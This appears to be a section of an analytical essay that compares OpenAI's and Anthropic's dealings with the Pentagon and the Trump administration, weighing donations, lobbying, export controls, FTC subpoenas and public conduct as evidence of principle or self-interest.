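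The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had stalled over bulk data, yet days later it let OpenAI add a sentence about commercially acquired data. Perhaps OpenAI's wording was weak enough for the Pentagon to accept, in which case OpenAI got less than Anthropic had demanded. Or the Pentagon may have given a friendly company what it refused an unfriendly one, which would support Amodei's charge. Public criticism of OpenAI's first version may also have changed the Pentagon's mind.

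### Donations, lobbying and favourable policy

Futurism's *Agnus Amodei* confirms that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and that Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024. Google and Microsoft also gave $1 million each to the inauguration fund, and Elon Musk of xAI spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024.

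Yet Anthropic, which by Amodei's account had given Trump nothing, received a contract in July 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so donations did not decide who got the original awards. They could still have affected how much trouble the government made for each company afterwards. Brockman's gift would also be an odd way to win a contract worth at most $100 million a year. If he wanted anything for OpenAI, it was probably friendlier policy in general.

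The companies differ even less in their lobbying. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million lobbying the federal government and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Google spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million. Anthropic lobbied on Pentagon procurement, among other topics. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

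The Trump administration has adopted policies the industry wanted. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres, and in December he issued an order meant to limit state AI laws. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had all opposed state regulation, arguing that fifty sets of rules would be difficult to comply with.

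Both orders came before OpenAI's classified agreement, so they cannot have been a reward for it. Faster permits also help Anthropic, which needs data centres as much as its rivals do. The critics' better argument is that companies comply to keep this support. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so companies that want one national rule still need allies in Washington. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. That spending is good evidence that OpenAI wants favourable regulation, but it does not link the Pentagon agreement to that aim.

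### How the government treated both companies afterwards

If compliance protects a company, the government should have treated OpenAI better than Anthropic after February 2026. In June it did, but only to a limited extent.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply, days after releasing Fable to the public. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company objected that the order did not specify any national security concern. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government lifted the controls about three weeks later.

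The government also asked OpenAI that month to release its latest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the model's users, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

Anthropic received an order that forced it to withdraw two models, while OpenAI received a request about a launch. A critic would expect this difference if compliance led to milder treatment, but Anthropic had already released Fable, so the government could no longer ask it to wait. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's vulnerabilities. That explanation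 comes from the government that imposed the controls, but it would justify different treatment if it were true.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treated the two companies much more alike. On 14 October, it sent civil subpoenas to both, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). It also planned to make top AI executives testify. OpenAI responded, "We will engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

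The subpoenas are good evidence that OpenAI's agreement, its lobbying and its president's $25 million did not give it general immunity. They are weaker evidence about what OpenAI wanted, because a company can seek protection and not get it. The FTC is also a separate agency with a different job, and a company on good terms with the Pentagon may have no influence there. A subpoena is not a penalty, so outsiders would have a better comparison if the FTC brings cases and they can see whether it punishes similar conduct equally.

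### The same charge against Anthropic

Pentagon officials accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity, and Hegseth implied the same with the phrase "corporate virtue-signaling." A reputation for safety is worth money to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to about $19 billion in the few weeks around the dispute. That increase is 50 times the maximum annual value of the Pentagon contract.

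The dispute probably caused little of that growth. Sales were already growing fast, and about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, which rarely choose a supplier within a week because of the news. The refusal also put some of that revenue at risk, and a company seeking publicity could have found a safer way.

Anthropic's private conduct is harder to explain as publicity. In September 2025, months before its quarrel with the Pentagon became public, it turned down contractors who wanted to use Claude for domestic surveillance. In January, it emailed Michael the same red lines it later defended in the press. Holding a position privately for months is better evidence of conviction than a public statement, though companies sometimes write emails with a future court case in mind.

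By early March, Anthropic's reputation had become a reason not to give in. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amodei could not capitulate "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. This pressure makes the limit more durable, but it also makes Anthropic's later firmness weaker evidence of its beliefs than its original refusal was.

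Anthropic also tries to influence the government. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI regulation. That is more than 11 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, expressed the usual suspicion about such spending to Earle: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

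That is possible, since a rich company can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than a start-up. But it doesn't fit every rule Anthropic has supported. California's SB 53, for instance, mainly burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals while sparing small developers.

Anthropic is also willing to seek the administration's favour. After a public argument with the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, Amodei published a post stressing how much the company cooperated with Trump's government, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In March 2026, Amodei offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost for as long as it needed. The offer protected troops during a war, and it was also a sensible way for a company facing a ban to appear cooperative.

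### Tests of conviction

The best test is whether a company accepts a significant loss that it could have foreseen and avoided. Anthropic passes because it refused even though Hegseth had told it what refusing would mean. OpenAI also suffered some losses for its position, including a boycott, a resignation and a restricted launch for GPT-5.6. The restricted launch is the most interesting of these because OpenAI deferred to the government to its own detriment. But Anthropic had just shown what might happen to a company that the government considered uncooperative, so OpenAI may have been avoiding a larger loss.

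Another test is whether a company treats governments consistently. A company that believes in deferring to elected leaders should defer to those of either party and be more reluctant to serve unelected rulers. OpenAI has not yet dealt with a Democratic president on these terms. In 2025 it announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Because the US government supported the project, OpenAI's decision fits a policy of following Washington better than one of favouring democracies.

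Anthropic restricted military use under both Biden and Trump. But in July 2025, Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. Seeking this money is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian governments, though it is different from selling them surveillance tools. Amodei admitted he was not happy about it.

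Disclosing terms matters because a company that means what it promises has less to fear from letting people read the contract. Outsiders can also look at how a company responds when its customer asks for more than before. A company that gives up a limit as soon as a customer objects probably never cared much about it.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs accepted | Some, for complying | Large, for refusing | Left Maven in 2018 after staff protests | None known |
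| Consistency across governments | Untested under a Democratic president since its deal | Limits under presidents of both parties, but Gulf investment | Dropped its pledges weeks into Trump's second term | Too little evidence |
| Disclosure of terms | Published extracts | Published its red lines but not its contract | Has not published its classified terms | Has not published its classified terms |
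| Conduct when demands change | Accepted "all lawful purposes", but says it rejected "minimal refusal rates" | Gave up most restrictions and kept two | Accepted classified work in April 2026 on unknown terms | Accepted classified work on unknown terms |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on disclosure, although it published its terms partly to defend itself. Google's and xAI's results mostly reflect how little they have said. Microsoft is hard to place because its clearest act of enforcement, cutting off services to an Israeli military unit, involved a foreign customer and followed a newspaper investigation. No comparable public case involves the US government.

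The Pentagon should face the same tests, since officials can also present an interest as a principle. It accepted a real loss when, during a war, it gave up the model it relied on most, which suggests that Hegseth and Michael meant what they said about company vetoes. They also demanded the same clause from every supplier. The Pentagon does worse on disclosure, because it redacted OpenAI's oversight terms, and on its response to new evidence, because it kept the designation after its lawyers had stopped arguing in Washington that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models.

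### Where the evidence cannot decide

For OpenAI, conviction and self-interest have mostly favored the same decisions. Someone who sincerely believed in deferring to elected officials would have signed in February 2026, and so would an opportunist who wanted government business and feared Hegseth. Either could have been expected to make Altman's public statements, so those statements can't establish which motive led OpenAI to sign. The donations can't either, since people also give money to politicians they agree with.

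Internal records might help. If OpenAI's managers discussed the designation, the value of future contracts or Anthropic's customers in the days before signing, their messages would show how much each mattered to the decision. Anthropic's lawsuit made its emails with the Pentagon public, but nothing similar is public for OpenAI, Google or xAI. Anthropic looks more principled than its rivals partly because outsiders know more about what it did in private.

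Future events could show more clearly whether the companies act on principle or self-interest. If a president whom OpenAI's leaders opposed demanded a lawful but unprofitable use of its models, OpenAI would no longer benefit from deferring. Anthropic would face a similar test if a terrorist attack made mass surveillance popular with its customers, because its red line against surveillance would then hurt its reputation instead of helping it.

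A smaller test may come sooner if OpenAI signs the separate agreement that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need. Outsiders could then compare the agreement's wording on purchased data with the sentence the company added in March 2026, when employees and customers were watching closely.
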